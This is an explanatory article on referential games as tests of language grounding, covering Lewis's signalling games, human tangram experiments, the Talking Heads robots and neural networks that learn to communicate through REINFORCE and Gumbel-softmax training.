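# Referential games as a test of language grounding, from signalling games to multimodal models

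## What is a referential game, and what does grounding mean in it?

A referential game is a cooperative game in which one player, the speaker, describes a target and another, the listener, must identify it among several candidates. It descends from a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, and psychologists have run versions of it with people since the 1960s. Since 2016, AI researchers have used it to see whether neural networks that start without a language can invent one. They now also use it to test and train large multimodal models, which take in images and text and produce text. The game appeals to researchers because it gives a simple score for whether a message got through, which is otherwise hard to measure. It is harder to determine what that score shows about the words in the message.

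In one round of a referential game, two players look at the same four photographs: a dog on a surfboard, a dog asleep on a sofa, a bicycle and a bowl of oranges. A frame on the speaker's screen, which the listener cannot see, marks the surfing dog as the target. The speaker types "the dog on the water", the listener clicks on the surfing dog, and both score a point. If the speaker had typed only "the dog", the listener would have had to guess between two photographs. "The second from the left" would not have helped, because each player sees the photographs in a different order. The four-image games in *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), a test of how multimodal models adapt to a partner, use the same shuffling.

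All four photographs are the candidates, and the three wrong ones are the distractors. Papers also call the players sender and receiver, director and matcher, or describer and guesser.

### The rules and the score

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, wrote the game down for two neural networks and two images. With $N$ candidates it has these parts:

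- a candidate set $C = \{x_1, \dots, x_N\}$ and a target position $t$, with every position equally likely;
- a speaker's policy $s$, the rule that turns what the speaker sees into a message, $m = s(C, t)$;
- a listener's policy $r$, the rule that turns the candidates and the message into a guess, $\hat{t} = r(C, m)$;
- a payoff of 1 to both players if $\hat{t} = t$, and of 0 to both if not.

The players share the payoff, so neither gains by misleading the other. In the 2016 experiments, the message was a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and the networks learned only from the payoff.

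With $N$ candidates, a listener that ignores the message and guesses is right in $1/N$ of rounds on average. That is 25% with four candidates and 10% with ten, so the same raw accuracy means different things in the two games. One rough correction, $(a - 1/N)/(1 - 1/N)$, rescales an accuracy $a$ so that chance scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A pair that wins 40% of rounds scores 1/5 with four candidates and 1/3 with ten.

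The number of candidates also determines how much information a message must carry. If the candidates are fixed, a listener following a rule picks one candidate for each message, so with $M$ possible messages it can be right about at most $M$ of the $N$ possible targets. To win every time, the pair needs $N$ different messages. Choosing one of $N$ equally likely targets takes $\log_2 N$ bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

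| Candidates | Chance level | Bits needed to win every time | Best possible score with only two messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.3 | 20% |
| 41 | 2.4% | 5.4 | 4.9% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 7 | 1.6% |

A winning message can leave out nearly everything in the picture, and a single word is often enough. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) reports games with ten candidates, all visible to the speaker, in which guessing would win 10% of rounds. On everyday photographs, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, won 91% of rounds when asked for one-word descriptions in ordinary language, and 100% when allowed up to a hundred words. It coined some of the single words, such as "Surfdog". That word leaves out the sea, the light and the breed of the dog, which the listener needs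 only if another candidate also shows a dog on a surfboard.

### What the design changes

The speaker in the opening round could see the distractors and so could choose words that ruled them out. This is the simplest case of pragmatic reasoning, which means choosing or interpreting words by considering the alternatives and what the partner will infer. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *ReferentialGym*, a catalogue of game variants with software for running them, use the term full observability for games in which the speaker sees the distractors. Under partial observability, the speaker sees only the target and has to send a message that would work against whatever distractors are likely to turn up.

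A speaker that sees both candidates has a large advantage over one that sees only the target when few messages are available. If two candidates are drawn independently from a big collection and only two messages are allowed, a speaker that sees both can win every round, for instance by sending one message when the target is the brighter image and the other when it is the darker. A speaker that sees only the target must in effect sort the whole collection into two groups beforehand. At best, the distractor falls into the target's group half the time and the listener has to guess, so the pair can win no more than 75% of rounds. With a hundred messages, the limit rises to 99.5%. Some of the speaker networks that Lazaridou and colleagues trained used only two symbols on pairs of images drawn from 463 kinds of object, yet won 99% of games, against a chance level of 50%, which was possible only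 because the speaker received both images.

The term "informed" has two meanings in this literature. In the 2016 paper, "informed sender" means a network architecture that compares the two images feature by feature. The alternative "agnostic" architecture also received both images, and its speakers succeeded with only two symbols. Later papers, including the one by Carmeli and colleagues, use "informed" for any speaker that sees the distractors, which is the meaning used here.

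If both players see the same picture of the target, they can win by communicating about brightness or background colour rather than the object shown. To prevent this, Lazaridou and colleagues showed the players different photographs of the same kind of thing. If the target was a dog, the speaker might get a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston Terrier. The networks still won between 92% and 100% of two-candidate games, depending on the architecture and vocabulary size. Denamganaï and Walker use the term "object-focused" for a related variant in which the players must recognise an object or scene from whatever viewpoint each of them has.

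The more similar the distractors are to the target, the more precise the message must be. Denamganaï and Walker report a comparison in which a goat appeared among sheep and cows, as it would in life, instead of among bikes and eggplants. With the similar animals, the networks learned more slowly and developed a code with a different structure. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) varies similarity across four levels, from distractors unrelated to the target to closely related ones. Similarity also mattered in the ten-candidate games that Carmeli and colleagues ran. GPT-4o's one-word descriptions won 91% of games with photographs but only 50% with computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes, where every candidate contains much the same things. Five-word descriptions raised the score on those scenes to 88%. Two games with the same chance level may therefore not be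 comparable.

Referential games also differ in how much the players may talk, and for how long. In the basic game, the speaker sends one message and the listener acts on it. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) allows much more exchange, and gives people and models the same task instructions. A director describes twelve baskets in order, and a matcher looks for each one in a pool that holds those twelve and some extras, so a random guess at any one basket succeeds less than once in twelve. The two may exchange questions and corrections as often as they like. In a repeated reference game, the same partners continue with the same items. *Talk Less, Interact Better* has six repetitions of its four images, for 24 trials in all, with a chance level of 25% on each. Repetition lets an experimenter see whether the partners come to rely on their earlier exchanges.

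### Picking out the target or rebuilding it

All of these games are discriminative, meaning that the listener picks the target from a set of candidates. In a generative game, the listener has no candidates and must reconstruct the target, or some of its attributes, from the message alone.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, set the two training objectives side by side. In the discriminative game the listener assigns a probability to each candidate, and the pair tries to minimise

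$$-\log P(\hat{t} = t),$$

which is zero when the listener is certain and right, and grows as the probability on the target shrinks. In the generative game the listener outputs an image $r(m)$, and the pair tries to minimise its squared distance from the target $x$,

$$\lVert r(m) - x \rVert^2 .$$

Other losses serve the same purposes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a study of tools that put a language model's internal states into words, uses a discriminative loss that penalizes the pair unless the target's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring distractor by a set margin. Denamganaï also points out that the target is the only image in the generative objective.

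The two objectives reward different codes. Ben Zion and colleagues proved this for the case where the speaker sees only the target, the distractors are drawn independently, and the listener has unlimited computation. The best discriminative listener assigns equal probability to all the candidates for which the speaker would have sent the message it received. The loss then depends only on how often a distractor shares the target's message, which is determined by how frequently the speaker uses each message. With two candidates, the best speaker minimises the sum of the squared message frequencies. That sum doesn't depend on which images share a message, so one symbol could cover zebras, teapots and motorways, and the code would still be optimal as long as the speaker used all symbols equally often.

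That possibility does not exist in the generative game, where the listener's best answer to a message is the average of all the images that share it. The loss is then the spread of those images around their average, so a good speaker must use the same message for similar images.

Their experiments with small networks and pictures of single coloured shapes partly supported this. With 41 candidates (chance 2.4%), the pairs trained to discriminate won 62% of rounds. The pairs trained to reconstruct, which chose the candidate nearest to their reconstruction, won 32%. For the reconstructing pairs, images that shared a message were 48% less spread out than when messages were randomly reassigned, compared with only 18% less for the discriminating pairs. The discriminating pairs therefore won more often with less coherent messages, though their messages were not arbitrary.

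### Two meanings of grounding

Researchers hope to learn from these games whether words are grounded, but they use "grounded" in two senses. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) traces these senses to different fields. In natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, grounding usually means linking words to something outside language, such as images or a database. In cognitive science, it means building common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and believe they share.

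Symbol grounding is the connection between words or symbols and the things they stand for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a system that only manipulates symbols could have this connection. His example is a person who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad proposed connecting some elementary words to sensory experience, so that other words defined in terms of them would be grounded too. For example, someone who has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra on first seeing one.

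Harnad also distinguished discriminating, a relative judgement about whether and how much two things differ, from identifying, an absolute judgement about whether a thing belongs under a name. In a referential game, a listener that hears "horse" and must choose between a horse and a teapot needs only a relative judgement about which fits better, so the game doesn't test whether it would also have accepted a donkey. A variant that Denamganaï and Walker list does test this, because the listener sees a single image and has to decide whether it is the one the speaker saw.

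Conversational grounding is the process by which partners establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. In a recorded conversation quoted by Clark and Brennan (1991) in *Grounding in Communication*, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On their account, Alan only presented his question by uttering it, and the contribution was complete once Barbara had given evidence that she understood. Partners need enough evidence to establish understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They take special care with references. For example, an expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump mentions "the small blue cap we talked about before?" and waits for a "yeah" before explaining where it goes.

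The two kinds of grounding can support each other. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of one person pointing to a flower and saying that it is a dahlia, so that the listener learns a word and sees what it refers to. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) add that two speakers may connect the same word to the world differently, because they have seen and learned different things, and must then work out a common use. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* treats the cognitive-science sense as including the other. When interpreting experiments, it is safer to keep the two separate, since a game can test one without testing the other.

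Designs that give the players different photographs of the target, or surround it with similar alternatives, bear on symbol grounding because they make it harder to win in ways that have little to do with what a word stands for. Conversational grounding requires that the listener be able to reply to the speaker. A game with one message and one guess has a presentation but no acceptance, because the listener cannot ask "which dog?" and the speaker cannot find out in time that the listener needed to ask. Dialogue allows such replies, and repeated play with one partner gives the pair earlier agreements to build on. Whether a win in any of these designs demonstrates either kind of grounding is in dispute. Even with dialogue, a listener that guesses right without asking anything scores the same as one that checked, and the difference is visible only in the transcript.

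## Where did the game come from?

Lewis designed his 1969 game, which has one message and one guess, to answer a question about how words get their meanings. Psychologists had been running a conversational version since 1964 to see how people settle on names for unfamiliar things. Thirty years after Lewis, a group led by Luc Steels gave another version to robots that started with no words.

### Two lanterns and a convention

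Lewis was answering W. V. Quine, who had argued that people could not have created language by agreement, because they would have needed a language to agree in. In his book *Convention*, Lewis replied that a convention doesn't require an agreement. Roughly, a regularity in people's behavior is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do, and if a different regularity would have served them just as well. Driving on the right fits this description, and Lewis argued that the meanings of signals do too.

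His example came from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church watches the British troops and hangs lanterns in the belfry, and Paul Revere sees the lanterns and raises the alarm. Suppose the troops are equally likely to come by land or by sea, the sexton hangs one lantern or two, and Revere prepares people for one route or the other. Both men want the preparation to match the route. This is a referential game with two candidates, in which the true route is the target, the lanterns are the message and Revere's choice is the guess.

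The sexton needs a rule that assigns a number of lanterns to each route, and Revere needs a rule that assigns a preparation to each number of lanterns. Each man has four possible rules. The table gives the share of nights on which each of the 16 pairs of rules succeeds.

| Sexton's rule | Revere: one means land, two means sea | Revere: one means sea, two means land | Revere: always land | Revere: always sea |
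|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always one | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two of the 16 pairs of rules always succeed, two always fail, and the other 12 succeed half the time, as often as Revere would by guessing. Lewis called the two perfect pairs signalling systems. They differ only in which signal goes with which route, so a single lantern could just as well mean "by sea" as "by land". Once the two men have settled on a system, though, neither can change his rule alone without cutting the success rate to 50% or zero.

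A signalling system is an equilibrium, a pair of rules that neither player can improve on by changing alone. The game also has other equilibria. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always prepares for land, they succeed half the time. Neither can do better by changing alone, because Revere ignores the lanterns and the sexton never varies them. Theorists call this pooling, because the sender uses one signal for different states. Four of the 16 possible pairs of rules are pooling equilibria. Another eight pairs also succeed half the time, but in each of them one player could raise the score to 100% by changing his own rule.

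With three states, three signals and three acts, the players can also get stuck with rules that succeed only some of the time. Suppose the troops might also stay in their barracks, and the sexton has the option of hanging no lantern. He hangs one lantern for an attack by either route and none if the troops stay put. Revere prepares for a land attack when he sees one lantern and otherwise goes home. With this arrangement, called partial pooling, they succeed on two nights in three, compared with one in three by guessing, and again neither can do better by changing his rule alone. Signalling systems are also much rarer in the larger game, where only 6 of the 729 pairs of rules always succeed.

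Lewis's players are people who reason about each other's expectations. Later theorists asked whether players that don't reason this way could also come to signal. *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* finds that whether evolution produces signalling depends on details such as population size and mutation. Unequal odds can also prevent it, as Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. Say the troops come by land four nights in five, the senders in a population hang their lanterns at random, and the receivers always prepare for land. The receivers succeed 80% of the time. A new receiver that responds to the lanterns will prepare for each route half the time and succeed only 50% of the time, so it dies out before any sender can make the lanterns informative. With equal odds, the old receivers would also succeed 50% of the time, so the new one would be at no disadvantage.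 When the odds are unequal, evolution can therefore end in either signalling or pooling, where the lanterns carry no information and the receivers ignore them. Pooling becomes more likely as the odds grow more lopsided.

Laboratory experiments with people show a similar pattern. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) had small groups play the game without agreeing on a code beforehand. The groups quickly developed conventions in the simple version, but were less likely to do so when there were more than two states or when some states were more likely than others.

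The 80% in the troop example also matters for interpreting scores. If some targets come up more often than others, a pair that communicates nothing can score far above $1/N$, so the proper baseline is the frequency of the most common target. Even a perfect score doesn't fully determine what a signal means. One lantern could mean "the troops are coming by land" or "prepare for the troops to come by land", and the players would act the same way in either case.

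### Shapes without names

The lanterns had no meaning before the game, but people who play in English already know thousands of meaningful words, so psychologists gave them things to describe that no word obviously fitted. In 1964 Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had pairs of people refer repeatedly to the same unfamiliar figures, and the descriptions got shorter. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) gives the example of a speaker who started with "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and ended with "martini". Follow-up experiments found that the shortening depended on evidence that the listener had understood, so practice alone does not easily explain it.

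Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, used tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part, with an opaque screen between partners and the same 12 figures on each side. One partner, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to lay out the figures in the same order as the director's, and they could talk as much as they needed. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time. The matchers misplaced 2% of the figures, compared with about 92% expected from a random order.

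One director's description of a figure became shorter over the rounds. In the first round it was "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second it was "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the matcher to confirm. By the third round the director had stopped asking but still mentioned the two arms. From the fourth round on, the director called the figure "the ice skater". The director also switched from "a person" to "the person" after one round, treating the figure as something both players now knew.

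Across all pairs and figures, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns fell from 3.7 to about one. They needed more words and turns in the first round because the pairs often had to negotiate a description. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", the matcher replied with a drawn-out "uh", and she said okay only after he added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. The director named the figure and the matcher accepted the name at once in only 18% of first-round placements, compared with 84% by the sixth round.

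Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued from this that referring is a joint activity. They opposed what they called the literary model, in which a speaker composes a description as if for a distant reader and the listener merely decodes it. Their own model is an early form of the presentation-and-acceptance account that Clark and Brennan later applied to conversation in general.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also tested a rival explanation. As the matcher places figures, fewer remain, so a description has fewer alternatives to rule out and can be shorter. If this were the only cause, descriptions should shorten from the first position to the twelfth by the same amount in every round. They shortened by 4.6 words per position in the first round but by only 0.4 in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that by then the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already accepted, whatever figures were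 left. That seems right, although eight-word descriptions have less room to shrink than 41-word ones, which must account for some of the difference.

In 1989 Michael Schober and Herbert Clark found better evidence that the listener's part matters. They repeated the task with silent overhearers, who tried to arrange the figures from what they heard, either on tape or in the same room. The overhearers heard the same words as the matchers but could not respond to the speaker, and they did worse. In later studies, people who only listened to or read such games still scored far above chance, so the short names are not a private code.

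The history a pair shares also affects what the speaker says to the next person. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports an experiment in which one pair's exchange about a figure fell from 54 words to 11 by the third round and 4 by the sixth. Directors could keep using such short references with a new partner who had been a side participant in the earlier rounds, but had to build up the description again with one who had not.

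In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark named these arrangements "conceptual pacts", meaning temporary agreements between particular partners on how to think of a thing, and so on what to call it. Their experiments used everyday objects as well as unusual ones. A director who had to pick out one shoe among several would call it something like "the loafer", and would often keep saying "loafer" when it was the only shoe left and "shoe" would have been enough. A speaker who chose words only to rule out the distractors would have no reason to do that. The pact explains why the director did, since the partners had already agreed to think of the shoe as the loafer.

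Researchers disagree about whether a pact belongs to one partner. Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar reported in 2002 that listeners found an object just as quickly when a new speaker used the established name, which suggests that they had simply learned the name. Charles Metzing and Brennan replied in 2003 by testing the opposite case. Listeners were slower when their old partner dropped an established name for a new one, but not when a new speaker used the new name. The two results are compatible, since a listener may use a familiar word whoever says it and still be surprised when a partner abandons it for no apparent reason.

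### What people keep and what they drop

Eight pairs are too few to study closely which words disappear. Hawkins and colleagues ran the tangram task online with typed messages, and analysed 83 games in which the software showed the director one target at a time. Each game had 72 trials with 12 candidates each, so chance accuracy was 8%. In the first round, matchers chose wrongly on about 20% of trials when they had typed something and 23% when they had stayed silent. By the last round most pairs were close to perfect, though the researchers had excluded eight pairs with persistently low scores. The 1986 task, with its 2% error rate, was easier in one respect, because matchers had to place all 12 figures before checking and could catch some mistakes by elimination.

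The share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last. Directors shortened their description of a tangram more if the matcher had chosen correctly the last time it came up.

As descriptions got shorter between the first and last rounds, the number of pronouns fell by 94% and the number of words like "the" and "a" by 93%, but nouns fell by only 59%. Words also had a slight tendency to disappear in grammatical groups, such as a whole modifying clause. A word was more likely to last if the director had at first used it for few of the other figures. The most distinctive words in a first description had a 24–31% chance of appearing in the last one, compared with 2.5–6.6% for words picked at random. One description, for example, began as a person raising their arms like a choir singer and ended as "choir singer".

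Hawkins and colleagues used the corpus to measure two properties that Lewis had attributed to conventions, arbitrariness and stability. They turned each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with related words had similar lists, and compared the lists. Descriptions of a figure became more alike from one round to the next within a pair, but less alike between pairs. For one tangram, long descriptions that were similar at first ended as "ghost" for some pairs and "angel" for others. It isn't clear why pairs diverge. Each director may have a favourite name from the start and hold it back until it seems safe to use, or may begin unsure and keep whatever happens to work.

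"Angel" is a convention in a weaker sense than Lewis's lanterns. Another pair of players could use "ghost" just as well, but probably not "bicycle", because the word has to fit the shape and the listener already knows what angels look like. We therefore learn a good deal about conversational grounding from the human experiments, but much less about symbol grounding, because the players' words are already connected to things.

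### Robots that made up their words

The Talking Heads experiment started without those connections. Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, describe software agents that took turns controlling pairs of steerable cameras in Paris, Brussels, Tokyo and other cities, and travelled between them over the Internet. The cameras faced a whiteboard with coloured geometric shapes on it. The agents began with no categories and no vocabulary, and played a referential game that the group called the guessing game. A round went like this:

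1. Each agent divides its camera image into objects and measures their colour, size and position. The speaker picks one object as the target.
2. The speaker looks for a category that fits the target and none of the other objects, such as "red" or "left". It makes categories by splitting a scale, for example horizontal position, into regions. If no category singles out the target, it creates a new one.
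3. The speaker sends the word with the highest score for that category. If it has no word, it makes up a random string of letters.
4. The listener interprets the word using its own scores and the scene, and points to an object by turning its camera.
5. Both agents adjust their scores. After a wrong guess, the speaker points to the target, and the listener stores a guess about what the word might have meant.

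The last step is what produces a shared vocabulary. Write $\sigma(w, c)$ for the score an agent gives to word $w$ as a name for category $c$, and $\delta$ for a small fixed step. After a success, in a simple version of the rule, both agents set

$$\sigma(w, c) \leftarrow \sigma(w, c) + \delta$$

and subtract $\delta$ from competing associations, such as another word for the same category. After a failure, they subtract $\delta$ from the association they used. Suppose an agent has two words for red, each with a score of 0.5, and $\delta$ is 0.1. One successful use of the first word makes the scores 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent will choose that word next time, which gives it another chance to succeed. Small accidents grow into conventions this way. In one stretch of 90,000 games, "wogglesplat" beat every other word for its meaning. The naming game, a simpler relative of this model, applies the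 same kind of update to words for objects and leaves out the formation of categories.

Two agents can use a word successfully for many rounds while understanding it differently. "Bozopite" meant "large in area" to some agents and "wide" to others, and since large shapes are usually wide, both groups kept succeeding. The difference showed only with shapes such as tall, narrow ones, and then one meaning gradually took over. A high success rate therefore shows only that the players' interpretations agree on the scenes they have met, and they may still disagree about the next one.

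The first run lasted four months in 1999 and included 400,000 games. The population grew to almost 2,000 agents, which created 8,000 words and 500 concepts. About 100 words formed a stable core, for categories that the researchers translate as up, down, left, right, red, green, large and small. A second run in 2000 nearly failed because so many agents joined early on that they could not at first form a shared vocabulary, though one eventually emerged.

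Pointing was essential at the start. In a simulation with 20 agents and 10 meanings, no vocabulary formed while pointing was highly unreliable. One formed when the researchers made pointing accurate, and it survived when they made pointing unreliable again. The agents didn't need a model of what their partners knew or believed. Steels and colleagues gave them a script for each round and a score table, and took the result as evidence that these are enough to develop words for visible things. The robots' words were therefore connected to the world, unlike Lewis's abstract signals, but the robots used hardly any of the back-and-forth through which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students reached an understanding.

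The result only partly resembled human language. The robots had words for simple visual categories, tolerated synonyms for a while, and kept their vocabulary as newcomers arrived. But they had no grammar: "Malewina" could mean "at the top, far left and not very red", though no part of the word stood for any part of that meaning. The categories did not exactly match English ones, and they varied between agents. People could also teach words to their agents through a website, so the robots did not invent the whole vocabulary themselves. Steels (2015) presents the experiment as the first large-scale one in which an open population of such agents created a new shared vocabulary about real scenes.

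Researchers began training neural networks to play the game the following year, drawing on all of this earlier work, from Lewis's shared payoff to Steels's learning by success and failure. In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) noted that the Talking Heads language bore little resemblance to natural language, and expected that their own agents' codes would also need to be tied to human language. They compared one such code, built on low-level features of the images, to a conceptual pact. The comparison is generous to the agents, since an outsider has a fair chance of working out which figure people mean by "the ice skater". Researchers later used the tangram task to test multimodal models that can already use English, with the human drop from 41 words to 8 as one standard for comparison.

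## Can neural networks that start without a language learn to play?

Neural networks can learn the game from wins and losses alone. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers trained them to play using single symbols, strings of symbols and two-way exchanges, sometimes in groups of up to a hundred. Those experiments are now dated and their networks were small, but researchers still use much of the method.

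### The case for learning by using language

In 2016, most language systems learned from recorded text, often with human annotations. In a proposal that year, Lazaridou and colleagues agreed that this is a good way to learn which words go together, but argued that it leaves out what people do with words, such as referring to a particular thing or asking a good question. They imagined an agent that wants an object another agent has. It tries various ways of asking, and gets the object only when the other agent understands.

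A network that starts without a language needs a partner to learn with. Human partners are too slow for training that takes thousands of rounds, and a scripted partner takes a lot of engineering. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore proposed that networks learn from each other, starting with referential games. They still wanted to use recorded text as well, following the example of AlphaGo, which had learned Go both from human games and by playing itself.

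The proposal was right that networks could develop a working code without any text, but passive learning went further than the proposal implied. Models such as GPT-4o learned largely from recorded material and can play the game in English.

### Two networks, two pictures and one symbol

Lazaridou and colleagues released the main experiment in December 2016 and presented it at a conference in 2017. It used photographs of 463 concepts, such as cats, apples and cars. For each game, the software picked two concepts and one photograph of each, then made one of the two the target. VGG, a network already trained to classify images, turned each photograph into a vector (a list of numbers). Depending on the run, the vector held either 4,096 visual features or the probabilities that VGG gave to 1,000 named classes. The players therefore started without words, but their input already reflected categories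 that people had chosen and labelled, whereas Steels's robots had to make their own categories.

The speaker computed a score $z_k$ for each symbol in a vocabulary of 10 or 100, turned the scores into probabilities, and drew one symbol at random according to them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The listener scored how well the symbol matched each image and drew its guess in the same way. The players trained for 50,000 games and shared no weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

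### Learning through a symbol

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It calculates these effects by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through every step of the calculation, so each step has to respond smoothly to small changes.

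Symbols are discrete, so the message does not change smoothly with the speaker's weights. Suppose the speaker gives symbol A a probability of 60% and symbol B 40%. If a tiny change in a weight raises A to 60.1%, the speaker will almost always send the same symbol as before, and the listener will respond in the same way. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the rare points where the symbol flips. Backpropagation stops at the message and gives the speaker no direction in which to improve.

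REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this by working with the probability of a message, which does change smoothly. If $\pi_\theta(m)$ is the probability that a speaker with weights $\theta$ sends message $m$, and $R$ is the payoff, the slope of the expected payoff is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m)\right].$$

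The software estimates this average from the games actually played. After each game, or a small batch of them, it makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ is a baseline, such as the recent average payoff, which reduces noise without changing the average direction.

For example, suppose the two scores are the weights, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, and the speaker sends B and the pair wins. The score of B rises by $0.5 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.3$ and the score of A falls by $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, so the probability of B rises from 40% to 55%. A loss would have left both scores unchanged. With a baseline of 0.5, a win would raise the probability of B to 47% and a loss would lower it to 33%.

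Steels's robots adjusted their word scores on the same principle, strengthening what had worked. The weakness of REINFORCE is that the speaker learns only about the symbol it sent in each game, and a listener guessing between two candidates wins half the time by luck. Both players in the 2016 experiment learned with REINFORCE, since the listener also drew its guess at random.

### Nearly perfect scores with very different codes

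The pairs won 99% or 100% of their test games, where chance was 50%. But the number of symbols they used depended on the speaker's architecture, which was either "informed", with a built-in comparison of the two images, or "agnostic", without one. The agnostic speaker could in principle have learned everything the informed one did, so the difference came from what each architecture made easy to learn.

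To see whether the symbols matched human categories, Lazaridou and colleagues measured cluster purity. They grouped the objects by the symbol that the speaker used most often for each, and compared the groups with 20 categories such as mammals, weapons and vehicles. If $G_k$ is the set of objects with symbol $k$, $H_j$ is the set in category $j$, and there are $n$ objects,

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_k \max_j |G_k \cap H_j|.$$

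Suppose one symbol covers six mammals and two weapons, and another covers three weapons and one fruit. The majorities are six mammals and three weapons, so purity is 9/12, or 75%. Chance purity is the purity after randomly reassigning the symbols among the objects. It rises with the number of symbols, because small groups often have a large majority by accident.

In the table, "same" and "different" refer to whether the players saw the same photographs or different ones of the same classes.

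| Photographs | Image vector | Speaker design | Vocabulary | Symbols used | Games won | Purity | Chance purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Class probabilities | Informed | 100 | 58 | 100% | 46% | 27% |
| Same | Visual features | Informed | 100 | 38 | 100% | 41% | 23% |
| Same | Class probabilities | Informed | 10 | 10 | 100% | 35% | 18% |
| Same | Visual features | Informed | 10 | 10 | 100% | 32% | 17% |
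| Same | Either | Agnostic | 10 or 100 | 2 | 99% | 19–21% | 15% |
| Different | Visual features | Informed | 100 | 43 | 100% | 45% | 24% |
| Different | Visual features | Informed | 10 | 10 | 100% | 37% | 18% |
| Different | Visual features | Agnostic | 100 | 2 | 92% | 23% | 16% |
| Different | Visual features | Agnostic | 10 | 3 | 98% | 28% | 16% |

The original paper labels the 15–27% figures for the same-photograph games as the gap between purity and chance, but they must be the chance levels themselves. If they were the gap, chance purity for one of the two-symbol codes would be 4%, which is impossible because purity cannot fall below 5% with 20 categories.

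Purity was above chance in every run, though even the best code left more than half the objects outside their group's majority category. A two-symbol code can match at most two of the 20 categories, so its low purity was unavoidable. When Lazaridou and colleagues analysed which symbols the speaker used for which pairs of images, they needed about 50 independent dimensions to summarise the pattern, so the 58 symbols were not just synonyms for two underlying signals.

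As expected, showing the players different photographs increased the gap between purity and chance, but only by three to six percentage points in comparable runs. In another variant, Lazaridou and colleagues also taught the speaker conventional labels, and people could then often guess its target.

These results show that two networks can create a code that lets them win nearly every game. However, the win rate reveals little about the code, since speakers with 2 symbols and speakers with 58 scored almost the same.

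### From one symbol to a sequence

*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) made the game harder in three ways. The speaker saw only the target, the listener chose among 128 photographs of everyday scenes, and a message could contain up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. That allows about $10^{56}$ messages of full length, and REINFORCE can try only a tiny fraction of them.

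They compared REINFORCE with a method based on the Gumbel-softmax distribution, which lets the speaker learn through the listener's own calculations. For each symbol $k$, the software draws a random number $u_k$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$g_k = -\log(-\log u_k).$$

Picking the symbol with the largest $\log p_k + g_k$ selects each symbol with exactly its probability $p_k$. This moves the randomness out of the choice, but picking the largest value is still a jump. Gumbel-softmax replaces the jump with a smooth blend of symbols:

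$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the blend comes to a single symbol. In the earlier example, the speaker gives 60% to A and 40% to B. If the random terms are 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the totals are $-0.31$ for A and $-0.02$ for B, so B's is higher. At $\tau = 1$ the blend is 43% A and 57% B, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it is 5% A and 95% B.

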